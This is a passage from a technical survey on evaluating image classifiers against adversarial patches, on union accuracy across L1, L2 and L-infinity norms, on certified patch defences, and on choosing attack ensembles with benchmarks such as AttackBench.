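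Patch-RS succeeded on 70.8% of placements on VGG and 30.4% on ResNet-50. A variant that used Square Attack to choose the content did about equally well, with 72.9% and 29.6%. The best earlier score-based methods reached 45.8% on VGG and 15.5% on ResNet-50. Attacks that use gradients do much better here too. With access to the network under attack, PGD patches succeeded on 99.6% of placements on VGG and 94.9% on ResNet-50.

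When the same PGD patches were tested on the other network, those made on ResNet-50 succeeded on 3.3% of placements on VGG, and those made on VGG never succeeded on ResNet-50. A model may therefore resist a downloaded patch only because the patch was made for a different model.

Averages over target classes also hide large differences. Patch-RS made each network predict "digital clock" in more than 90% of placements. When the target was "colobus monkey", it succeeded in 80.1% of placements on VGG and none on ResNet-50. With only ten target classes, the average depends a lot on which classes the evaluator picks.

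### Several patches and other shapes

LOAP and Patch-RS were designed to place one square patch. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu extended their L0 attack to several patches and to any shape that fits in a small grid. The structured version scores every position where a patch could go, rather than every pixel. With a budget of two patches, it selects the two highest-scoring positions.

The attack then has to turn the selected positions into a mask of pixels:

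m = min(TConv(v, k), 1)

Here v is 1 at the selected positions and 0 elsewhere, and k is a small grid of ones and zeros that describes the shape. The transposed convolution, TConv, places a copy of k at each selected position. Where ones from two copies overlap, they add up to 2, and taking the minimum brings the value back to 1. A grid full of ones gives a square, and other grids give stars, hearts or letters. If k is a single 1, the attack reduces to the ordinary L0 attack.

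The attack updates the score for each position by summing the mask's gradient over the pixels that a patch there would cover. Like the L0 version, it stores a colour for every pixel in the image, so a patch that moves takes on the colours stored at its new position, whereas in LOAP it keeps its old content.

When patches overlap, fewer might be enough to cover the same pixels, which makes the budget slightly ambiguous. The number of positions the attack selects is never below the minimum needed to cover those pixels, so the attack always stays within its budget. In Zhong and Liu's simulations with fewer than five 3 × 3 patches, the minimum averaged more than 95% of the number selected.

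The structured version of Sparse-AutoAttack again runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, which Zhong and Liu extended to custom shapes. Sparse-PGD takes colour steps one twentieth as large as in the L0 attack, and it draws new scores after 50 iterations without a change instead of three. Both changes give it more time to refine the content at one position.

The table shows robust accuracy in percent. "Scattered pixels" means the sTRADES model on CIFAR-10 and the sAT model on ImageNet-100. "Same threat" means a model trained with Sparse-PGD against the patches in that row. The ImageNet-100 figures come from 500 images.

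| Threat | Trained against | Unaltered images | Sparse-RS | LOAP | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 | Nothing | 93.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 | Scattered pixels | 89.8 | 56.4 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 44.3 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 | Same threat | 89.5 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 55.9 |
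| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 | Scattered pixels | 89.8 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 | Same threat | 87.9 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 | Scattered pixels | 86.2 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 | Same threat | 81.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 35.8 | 73.2 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100, one 14 × 14 | Same threat | 80.0 | 57.2 | 73.0 | 41.2 | 71.2 | 39.6 |

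Projected Sparse-PGD was the strongest attack in every row, and the rest of the ensemble lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points more. Under L0, Sparse-RS was by far the strongest attack in the ensemble against models trained with Sparse-PGD, but under patches it was much weaker than projected Sparse-PGD, even on models trained with Sparse-PGD against the same patches. So for patches, using gradients makes attacks stronger against defended networks as well as undefended ones.

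Training against scattered pixel changes gives only partial protection against patches. The sTRADES model kept 61.7% accuracy when Sparse-AutoAttack could change any 20 pixels, but 26.7% against one 5 × 5 patch, which covers 25 pixels.

In one case, Sparse-AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that LOAP found. With a single 14 × 14 patch, the ImageNet-100 model trained against scattered pixels kept 14.6% accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack and 10.2% under LOAP. Evaluators should therefore run LOAP as well, since it takes little compute and gives an independent check on models trained with Sparse-PGD.

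Zhong and Liu also limited how much each pixel in the shape could change, so the patch resembles a faint watermark. On an ordinary ImageNet-100 model, a letter "A" covering 1,747 pixels reduced accuracy to 2.0% with changes of at most 8/255. A circle covering 208 pixels reduced accuracy to 44.2% at the same limit and to 8.8% at 64/255.

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces ATOS, a white-box attack that looks for compact perturbations without fixing the number of patches in advance. It replaces the count of changed groups with a smooth approximation, much as σ-zero does for single values. A group can be one colour value, one pixel or a block of adjacent pixels, and blocks can overlap. ATOS succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, with sparser and more compact changes than earlier attacks. These results don't include robust accuracy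 for a fixed patch budget, so ATOS can't yet replace LOAP or Sparse-PGD in this kind of test.

### Certified defences as a check on attacks

For some patch defences, an evaluator can also compute a guaranteed minimum. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, describe a defence that works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is:

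1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose prediction differs from the majority and apply every mask again on top of the existing one. If all the new predictions agree with that image's first prediction, return that label.
3. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

An image is certified if the classifier labels the unaltered version correctly under every pair of masks. No patch of the assumed size can then change the defence's answer. At least one mask completely hides the patch, so the correct label appears in the first round, and if all the predictions agree, they agree on that label. A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then predicts the correct label. If the correct label is in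 the minority, the prediction from the mask that hides the patch passes the second round. The defence therefore falls back on the majority label only if that label is correct.

The masks have to be larger than the patch, because trying every position would take too much computation. Suppose the patch is 32 × 32 on a 224 × 224 image, about 2% of the pixels, and there are six mask positions along each side. The positions are then up to 33 pixels apart, so each mask must be 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. This gives 36 masks and 666 combinations of one or two masks, and the classifier has to be run once for each combination.

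For a square patch covering 2% of the pixels anywhere on an ImageNet picture, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test images, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ones. The certified figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) also notes, so we know without running an attack that robust accuracy is between 62.1% and 83.9%. If an attack appeared to push it below 62.1%, there would have to be a mistake, such as a patch larger than the threat model allows.

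The lower bound on robust accuracy from a certificate and the upper bound from an attack can be very far apart. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinary convolutional network, the certificate covered 1.7% of images, while accuracy under a real patch was 72.8%, which leaves the true robust accuracy almost undetermined. Training the network on masked images raised the bounds to 53.5% and 80.9%. A ResNet-50 trained the same way had bounds of 60.0% and 85.7%.

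Gaps of more than 25 points remain between the upper and lower bounds, and either bound could be loose. The attack optimised its patch against the undefended network instead of the whole defence, so a better attack would probably lower the upper bound. The lower bound may also be too low, because an image fails certification if two masks hide too much of the sign, even if no patch could exploit this. The original defence certified so few images because the network misclassified signs with masks over them.

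Certificates of this kind apply to the whole defence, not to the classifier alone, and only for the patch sizes and shapes that the masks were designed for. Some certified defences guarantee less because they only raise an alarm when they detect a patch, so an attacker may be able to stop the system from giving any answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports the first real patch attack on defences of this type. For several of them, the gap between the certified share of images and the defence's measured success rate was smaller on ImageNet than on traffic signs or CIFAR-100.

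Later work has extended certificates to classifiers that give an image several labels (*PatchDEMUX*, 2025) and to images that may already contain a patch (*MRCert*, 2026). Papers on certified defences also tend to use the same patch sizes. Following earlier work, *CertMask* (2025) uses patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels on ImageNet, and 0.4% and 2.4% on CIFAR-10 (2 × 2 and 5 × 5 pixels). Attack papers could make their results easier to compare with certificates by using these sizes too.

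### Is there a standard patch benchmark?

None of the patch benchmarks and ensembles discussed here is as well established as AutoAttack is for L-infinity. Structured Sparse-AutoAttack is the closest to AutoAttack in design, but one older attack has already beaten it by more than four points, and the published results cover only a few models. The recent benchmarks measure other things.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) introduces PatchMap, which tests how much a patch's position affects image classifiers. It pastes ten existing universal patches, each at three sizes (50, 25 and 10 pixels wide), onto all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 12,544 positions per image, for about 19 billion possible placements. This searches positions much more thoroughly than LOAP's local shifts do. But PatchMap uses the same patches for every model, and Croce and colleagues' universal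 patches transferred badly between networks. A good result on PatchMap is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a patch made specifically for it.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) provides a broader benchmark for object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. It argues that earlier evaluations were inconsistent and incomplete, and tests 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, producing a dataset of 94,000 images. How accurately a defence located the patch was a poor guide to how well it protected the detector. A much better guide was the detector's average precision on the attacked object, which measures how reliably it still finds that object. Many defences were still vulnerable to attacks adapted to them, so a good score on the fixed dataset isn't enough to show that a defence is robust.

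Papers on new defences still sometimes rely on narrow comparisons. *PatchBlock* (2026) reports 68.65% robust accuracy on ImageNet for its defence and 60% for Jujutsu, an earlier defence, but this comparison uses only one patch attack. The ranking could easily change under LOAP, or if each defence faced an attack designed specifically for it.

For printed patches, *AdvScene* (2026) measures when and where an attack works instead of giving a single robust accuracy. It reconstructs real scenes in three dimensions, places a fixed patch in them, and varies the viewpoint, distance and surroundings. Matching photographs of real patches help calibrate the results. This is a better guide to whether a particular patch would fool a camera on the road. A model that resists one patch from most viewpoints may still be vulnerable to another, so testing worst-case robustness requires an attack that optimises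 the patch's content for that model.

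## How is robustness to several norms at once measured?

Most of the tests so far assume an attacker who is limited to one kind of change. A real attacker could try a faint change to the whole image, then a strong change to a few values, and keep whichever fools the model. Union accuracy measures resistance to this attacker. It is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm, usually L-infinity, L2 and L1. CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness to these three norms have scored between about 35% and 53% at the usual budgets.

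### Union, average and worst-norm accuracy

Suppose an evaluator attacks ten images that the model classifies correctly. The L1 attack makes the model misclassify images 1 to 4, the L2 attack images 3 to 6, and the L-infinity attack images 5 to 8. Accuracy is 60% under each norm, so the average accuracy and the accuracy under the worst single norm are both 60%. But the model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under all three attacks, so the union accuracy is 20%.

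The three measures always fall in the same order:

union accuracy ≤ worst-norm accuracy ≤ average accuracy

Union accuracy equals worst-norm accuracy only if the attack in the worst norm also breaks every image that the other attacks break. At the other extreme, if attacks in different norms never break the same image, the union error rate is the sum of the error rates for each norm.

Tramèr and Boneh consider average accuracy the clearest measure of the trade-off between norms, and union accuracy the more natural one for security. Union accuracy also takes less computation to measure, because once an attack in one norm succeeds on an image, the evaluator can skip that image in the other norms. Average accuracy requires attacking every image in every norm.

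### How one weak attack inflates the score

Suppose the L1 attack in the example is too weak to break images 1 and 2. No other attack breaks them, so union accuracy doubles to 40%. If instead the L2 attack fails on every image, L2 accuracy rises to 100% and the average to 73%, but union accuracy stays at 20% because the other two attacks break images 3 to 6. A weak attack inflates union accuracy only when it fails on images that no other attack in the set can break.

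On Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST model trained against L-infinity attacks, PGD under L2 with a budget of 2 left 78.1% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted label, left 14.0%. The gap comes from thresholding in the model's first layer, which also weakened SLIDE under L1. With label-only attacks included for every norm, the model's union accuracy was 6.8%.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found a similar failure on CIFAR-10. Their L1-trained model kept 69.1% accuracy under the L1 version of PGD used in its training, but only 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. Their PGD attacks in the other two norms left it with 29.8% and 28.9% accuracy. The full set of attacks reduced its union accuracy to zero.

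### How the evaluations developed

The main CIFAR-10 results use different budgets and attacks, so the union accuracies in this table are not a ranking. The table lists budgets in the order L-infinity, L2, L1.

| Evaluation | Training method | Budgets | Attacks | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | MAX | 4/255, none, 2000/255 | PGD for L-infinity, three attacks for L1 | 61.1 |
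| Maini and colleagues | MSD | 0.03, 0.5, 12 | 15 attacks | 47.0 |
| Croce and Hein | E-AT, fine-tuned | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | Two versions of APGD per norm | 42.2 |
| Jiang and Singh | RAMP, from scratch | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | AutoAttack | 44.6 |

Tramèr and Boneh's MAX method attacks each training image in every norm and trains on the most damaging result, while their AVG method trains on all the results. They compared the resulting models with a ceiling set by specialised models, since a single model can't be expected to beat those in their own norms. On CIFAR-10, the specialised models had 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 66.2% under L1 attacks. The ceiling for the union of the two attacks was the lower of the two figures, about five points above the MAX model's accuracy. On MNIST with all three norms, the ceiling was 71.8% and the MAX model reached only 52.4%.

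Maini and colleagues introduced multi steepest descent (MSD), an attack that tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. They tested on 1,000 images with four L-infinity attacks, eight L2 attacks and three L1 attacks, most with ten random restarts. The model trained with MSD had 47.0% accuracy under these attacks, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX.

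They also measured how much the strength of the attacks affects the result. Their MNIST model had a union accuracy of 65.2% under a smaller set of attacks without restarts, chosen to resemble Tramèr and Boneh's evaluation, and 58.4% under the full set with restarts. Even the full set was too weak under L1 on CIFAR-10. L1-AutoAttack later reduced the MSD model's L1 accuracy to 46.5%, slightly below the union accuracy that Maini and colleagues had reported for all three norms.

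*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) replaced the long list of attacks with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, run in each norm. This shorter evaluation is reasonable for adversarially trained models, but it would be a poor test of a model that masks its gradients.

They used it to compare five ways of fine-tuning the same network, a ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity attacks. Each method ran for three epochs (passes through the training data). SAT picks a norm at random for each batch of images. Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), their own method, alternates between L1 and L-infinity and leaves out L2. The accuracies are percentages, and those for the fine-tuned models are averages over five runs.

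| Fine-tuning | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 38.5 | 7.7 | 151 |
| SAT | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 161 |
| AVG | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 52.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| MAX | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 52.8 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 53.0 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

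E-AT has the best average accuracy, and MSD has the best union accuracy. MAX has the lowest average but ties for second on union accuracy. The union accuracies of all three are too close to rank, since the standard deviation between runs was up to 0.8 points. The clearest difference is that E-AT takes about half as long as MSD and a third as long as MAX.

The table also suggests that attacks in different norms mostly succeed on the same images. If robustness in one norm were unrelated to robustness in another, the E-AT model's three single-norm accuracies would imply a union accuracy of about 21%. The measured union accuracy is 42.2%, only two points below the model's L-infinity accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh noticed the same pattern and suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. So the ten-image example exaggerates the usual gap between union and worst-norm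 accuracy, at least for models trained on several norms.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) trained models to give similar outputs on the L1 and L-infinity adversarial versions of an image whenever the model classified one of the two correctly. This is meant to keep the model robust to one norm as it learns the other. Their ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 81.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.6% union accuracy. Their best fine-tuned model reached 53.3% union accuracy, compared with just over 51% for Croce and Hein's largest E-AT model. On ImageNet, their best union accuracy was 29.1%.

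### One norm's score does not predict another's

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack in three norms on 20 CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images and the usual budgets. The table shows five of the models. The average column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | L-infinity | 67.8 | 70.9 | 10.3 | 49.7 |
| Rade | L2 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 | 54.8 |
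| Jiang | L1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| Maini | All three | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 | 45.2 |
| Zhong | L0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The Cui model ties for first place under L-infinity but loses nearly all its robustness under L1. The Zhong model has almost no robustness in these three norms, although it ranks fourth of the 20 under L0. The top-ranked L0 model, by the same researchers, has similarly little robustness in the three norms.

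Average accuracy hides the Cui model's weakness. The Cui model's average is 4.5 points higher than the Maini model's, but its union accuracy can't be above 10.3%, while the Maini model's could be as high as 35.5%. The Rade model has the highest upper bound on union accuracy of all 20 models, 43.1%, although it was trained against L2 alone. This fits Croce and Hein's description of L2 as an intermediate case that gives partial robustness to both L1 and L-infinity. The actual union accuracies could be lower than these upper bounds, because Scionis and colleagues report each norm separately.

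The Maini model's 35.5% under L-infinity is surprisingly low. Maini and colleagues reported 48.0% for MSD and 42.5% for AVG with a budget of 0.03, slightly smaller than 8/255. Scionis and colleagues don't specify which of the Maini models they tested, so the gap may reflect a different model as well as a stronger attack.

### Scoring many attack types and strengths

Union accuracy becomes less informative as the list of attacks grows, because one very strong attack can push every model's score close to zero and make the models indistinguishable. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) therefore uses a competitiveness ratio, which measures how close a model comes to the best available model for each attack. A model with low accuracy on a hard attack can still score well if the other models do just as badly.

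A simple ratio, a model's accuracy divided by the best accuracy under the same norm, shows where each model falls behind. The best accuracies in Scionis and colleagues' tests were 67.8% under L-infinity, 77.1% under L2 and 52.0% under L1. The Cui model reaches 100%, 92% and 20% of these, in the same order. The Rade model reaches 65%, 100% and 83%, and the Maini model 52%, 76% and 79%. The ratios depend on which models are in the comparison. If someone added a much better L1 model, every other model's L1 ratio would fall even though those models had not changed.

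*MultiRobustBench* also defines stability, which measures whether robustness degrades smoothly between attacks of similar difficulty. For example, a model trained with a budget of 0.50 shouldn't lose most of its robustness at 0.51. Comparing different types of attack requires a common scale of difficulty. One option is the lowest error rate that any model in the comparison achieves against each attack.

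### Mixtures of perturbation types

A union of norm balls lets the attacker choose a different norm for each image but not combine norms on one image. In Tramèr and Boneh's affine attacks, the attacker applies two perturbation types to the same image, using a fraction β of the budget for one and 1 − β for the other.

With an equal split between L-infinity 8/255 and L1 12, the attacker could turn two black pixels white and change every other value by 4/255. This change has an L-infinity norm of 1, an L2 norm of about 2.6 and an L1 norm of about 54. It is far outside all three of the usual balls, so no attack in a standard union test would produce it.

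For a linear classifier with two classes, mixing norms doesn't help the attacker, because the effect of a mixture on the classifier's score is the weighted average of the two separate effects. If the best L-infinity change lowers the score by 3 and the best L1 change lowers it by 2, an equal mixture lowers it by 2.5, which is less than the L-infinity change achieves alone.

A non-linear classifier, however, can resist an attacker who must choose one norm but fail against one who combines norms. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a problem with one strong feature, which usually matches the correct class, and at least 200 weak features that are only informative together. An L1 attack can reverse the strong feature, and an L-infinity attack can reverse the weak ones. One non-linear classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy when the attacker has to choose between the two attacks. But an attacker who combines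 them can use a third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the L-infinity budget to remove the information in the weak ones. No classifier can then do better than guessing.

On real images, mixing L-infinity and L1 had a small effect. It reduced the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 MAX model from 61.1% to 58.0%, or by 31 of the 1,000 test images. They interpret this as agreeing with the linear theory, since networks are close to linear near the data. Some of the drop could come from attacking each image one more time rather than from the mixing.

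Mixing L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. The linear argument doesn't apply here, because a rotation moves pixels instead of adding a fixed change to them. A small rotation can also do as much damage as a large one, which leaves part of the budget free for noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this mixture is stronger even against some linear classifiers.

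### Norms between the usual ones

Mixtures also help explain what a test of L1 and L-infinity implies about the norms in between. The set of all mixtures of the two balls is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein use an exact formula for the largest L2 ball that fits inside this hull:

ε₂ = ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²)

Here α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the ratio is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so ε₂ is about 0.61. A linear classifier that resists both the L1 and L-infinity attacks must also resist every L2 change up to 0.61, which is more than the usual budget of 0.5. Without the linear assumption, the guaranteed radius is only about 0.22, the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the union of the L1 and L-infinity balls.

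This is why E-AT can leave L2 out of training. When Maini and colleagues left L2 out of MSD training on MNIST, accuracy under PGD fell by about two points for L2 and one point for the other two norms. Neural networks are only approximately linear, so an evaluator should still run the L2 attack.

Jiang and Singh also focus on L1 and L-infinity, but their stated reason is that these two balls have the largest volumes at the usual budgets. This is incorrect for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values under the standard volume formulas, which make the L-infinity ball the largest, L2 second and L1 the smallest. The convex hull is a better justification for the same choice.

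Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied norms with p between 1 and 2 on nine networks and four datasets. They measured how concentrated each perturbation was on a few values and how smoothly it varied across the image. The best compromise between concentration and smoothness was at p = 1.3 to 1.5. Concentration peaked around p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1, partly because they used L1-APGD at p = 1 and a different algorithm for all other values. At p = 1.01, that algorithm usually changed fewer pixels than L1-APGD did.

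An attacker who wants a change that is both sparse and smooth might therefore choose a norm that standard tests leave out. But the experiments can't show whether models are less robust to these norms, because Duhme and colleagues adjusted every budget until accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. An evaluator who wanted to test this would need to fix the budgets in advance. A natural choice is an L1.5 radius of about 1.65, because a ball of that size fits inside the convex hull of the usual L1 and L-infinity balls. If a model loses much more accuracy inside that ball than in the usual union test, the linear approximation is misleading for that model.

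### L0 changes, patches and unseen attacks

The usual union includes only very small L0 budgets, because an L1 budget of 12 allows only four pixels to be changed completely. A 5 × 5 patch can have an L1 norm of up to 75.

Training against the usual three norms still seems to help with L0. Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under the accuracy-versus-budget curve, relative to a hypothetical model that matches the most robust real model on each image. Under L0, the Maini model came second of 20, Jiang's L1-trained model third and the Cui model 11th. However, a model's rank is weak evidence of its absolute robustness, and Scionis and colleagues used no patch or black-box attacks.

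Robustness can also fail to carry over to changes that no norm describes well. A CIFAR-10 model that Tramèr and Boneh trained against L-infinity attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, but its union accuracy was 8.7% once they added small rotations and shifts. Jiang and Singh report a union accuracy of 26.1% for their method on a set of attacks that it hadn't used in training.

The definition of union accuracy allows an evaluator to add 20-pixel and patch attacks to the list. Adding them can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the result would need a different name from the three-norm figure, or at least a full list of the threats it covers.

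### Who sets the budgets?

The usual budgets are conventions inherited from earlier papers. Tramèr and Boneh used 4/255 for L-infinity on CIFAR-10, and later papers settled on 8/255. On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues use 4/255 for L-infinity, 3 for L2 and 40 for L1. *RoBIC* (2021) criticises benchmark budgets as arbitrary and proposes a measure that doesn't need one. Duhme and colleagues make the same criticism five years later. Their rule adjusts the budget so that every model ends up at a third of its normal accuracy. It is useful for comparing perturbations, but it can't rank models by accuracy.

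The relative sizes of the budgets determine which norm matters most to union accuracy. Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 initially had a union accuracy of only 7.7%, entirely because it was weak against L1 attacks. Fine-tuning with E-AT raised this to 42.2% but lowered L-infinity accuracy from 48.1% to 44.3%. If the L1 and L2 budgets were small enough, the original model would have the higher union accuracy.

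The training budgets don't have to match the test budgets. To get the best results from MAX and AVG on CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues reduced the L2 budget in training to 0.3 but still tested at 0.5. On MNIST, they raised the L1 training budget from 10 to 12. These adjustments are legitimate as long as the test stays fixed, but a method's score then partly reflects how carefully someone tuned it for one set of budgets.

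Rankings within a single norm also change with the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. At the usual budget of 0.5, a model by Wang and colleagues kept 71.1% accuracy and the Maini model kept 58.9%, but the Maini model overtook it at larger budgets.

Plotting accuracy against the budget avoids having to choose a single value, but a union has three budgets to vary. An evaluator could scale all three by the same factor and plot union accuracy against that factor. The evaluator would still have to choose the ratios between the budgets, so the single-norm accuracies should appear alongside the union accuracy to show which norm causes most of the errors.

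## Can one procedure build good ensembles for every norm?

Researchers picked the members of AutoAttack, L1-AutoAttack and Sparse-AutoAttack by hand, one threat model at a time. Scionis and colleagues instead wrote an algorithm that chooses an ensemble from a pool of attacks, and used it for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. The pool contains only minimum-norm attacks, so one run estimates accuracy at every budget. On models not used in the selection, the ensembles were stronger than AutoAttack under L2, slightly stronger under L1 and about equal under L-infinity. The L0 ensemble is harder to judge, because AutoAttack has no L0 version and the pool leaves out random search, which is often the strongest L0 attack.

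### Scoring an attack over all budgets

For each image, a minimum-norm attack returns a distance, the size of the smallest change it found that causes an error. The share of images with a distance above ε is the measured robust accuracy at ε, and plotting this share against ε gives a robustness curve. Stronger attacks find smaller changes, so they produce lower curves.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compare each attack's curve with the best curve that a whole pool of attacks can produce. To build the best curve, they take the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Their optimality index is

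(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. One attack finds distances of 1, 3, 3 and 4. The area under each curve equals the average distance, so A* is 2.5 and A is 2.75. With ε₀ = 4, the attack's index is 1.25/1.5, or 83%. An attack that found the smallest known distance for every image would score 100%.

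The hardest image strongly affects the index because its distance sets ε₀. If the fourth image needed a change of 10 instead of 4, the same mistake on the second image would leave the index at 96%. A few very robust images therefore make every attack look close to optimal, and differences of a percentage point or less can be hard to interpret.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine models, with at most 2,000 queries (forward or backward passes) per image. For fixed-budget attacks such as APGD, they searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack succeeded. σ-zero had the highest L0 index, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet, while PGD0 scored 66.7% and 39.2%. In the other norms, the best single attack on CIFAR-10 scored between 92.9% and 97.6%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best ones missed some smaller perturbations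 that another attack found.

Implementations of the same attack also performed very differently in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10 under L1, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the widely used ART library scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, therefore advise checking an implementation carefully before using it to test a model.

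### The attacks in the pool

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which works in all four norms. FMN is a form of PGD that changes its budget as it runs. Until it first succeeds, it estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the model's margin by the size of the gradient. If the margin is 3 and the gradient has length 2, the L2 boundary should be about 1.5 away. After that, FMN shrinks the budget when the current image fools the model and enlarges it otherwise. For example, with a rate of 5%, a success at 1.6 reduces the budget to 1.52, and a failure at 1.52 raises it to 1.596. The rate falls during the run, so the attack settles near the boundary.

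Under L1, FMN projects onto the ball and then clips to the colour range, the same shortcut that SLIDE uses. FMN builds on DDN, an older attack that only works in L2. DDN always rescales the perturbation to the full budget, and Pintor and colleagues argue that this hinders the search in sparse norms.

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) treats the search as a game between two players. The first changes the image to reduce a weighted sum of the perturbation's norm and a loss that is high while the model classifies the image correctly. The second sets the weights, putting more on the loss while the model is right and less once it is wrong. EAD repeats its whole search to find a good weight, whereas these primal-dual attacks adjust the weight during a single run.

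The simpler primal-dual attack, PDGD, follows the gradient of the weighted sum. Scionis and colleagues use it for L2. The other version, PDPGD, also handles norms that have no useful gradient. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies an operation that reduces the norm. For L1, this operation subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero. With a strength of 0.1, changes of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.04 become 0.4, 0.05 and 0. For L0, it keeps large changes and sets the rest to zero. At the same strength, the cut-off is √0.2, or about 0.45, so only the change of 0.5 remains.

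Under L0, PDPGD deletes small changes at every step, so it can discard new pixels too early, as PGD0 does. This may be why it scored only 39.3% under L0 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench. Scionis and colleagues replaced this deletion step with a milder operation, based on a norm with p = 2/3, that Matyasko and Chau had also tried.

APGD needs a fixed budget, so Scionis and colleagues built a minimum-norm version, APGDmin, for L1, L2 and L-infinity. It combines APGD's steps with FMN's changing budget. The step size grows and shrinks with the budget, and at each checkpoint the attack halves the step and restarts from the best adversarial example so far. The L1 version keeps L1-APGD's exact projection and adaptive sparsity. The pool also includes DDN, σ-zero for L0, and ALMA for L1 and L2. ALMA adjusts a penalty weight as it runs.

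### Choosing queries one purchase at a time

Scionis and colleagues expanded the pool by running most attacks from five random starting points and against each of the nine most likely wrong classes, in addition to the basic run. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries. Under L0, for example, three attacks with 15 runs each would need 45,000 queries per image. The algorithm has to find a much cheaper combination that comes close to the same curve:

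1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every way to add a run or extend one that is already in the ensemble, in steps of 100 queries.
3. For each option, divide the increase in the average optimality index by the number of queries it would add.
4. Choose the option with the highest gain per query, and repeat until the total reaches its limit or nothing improves the index.

Suppose extending a σ-zero run by 200 queries would raise the index by 0.4 points, and a new 1,000-query PDPGD run would raise it by 1 point. The algorithm extends σ-zero because that gains 0.2 points per 100 queries, compared with 0.1 for PDPGD. It can still choose PDPGD later.

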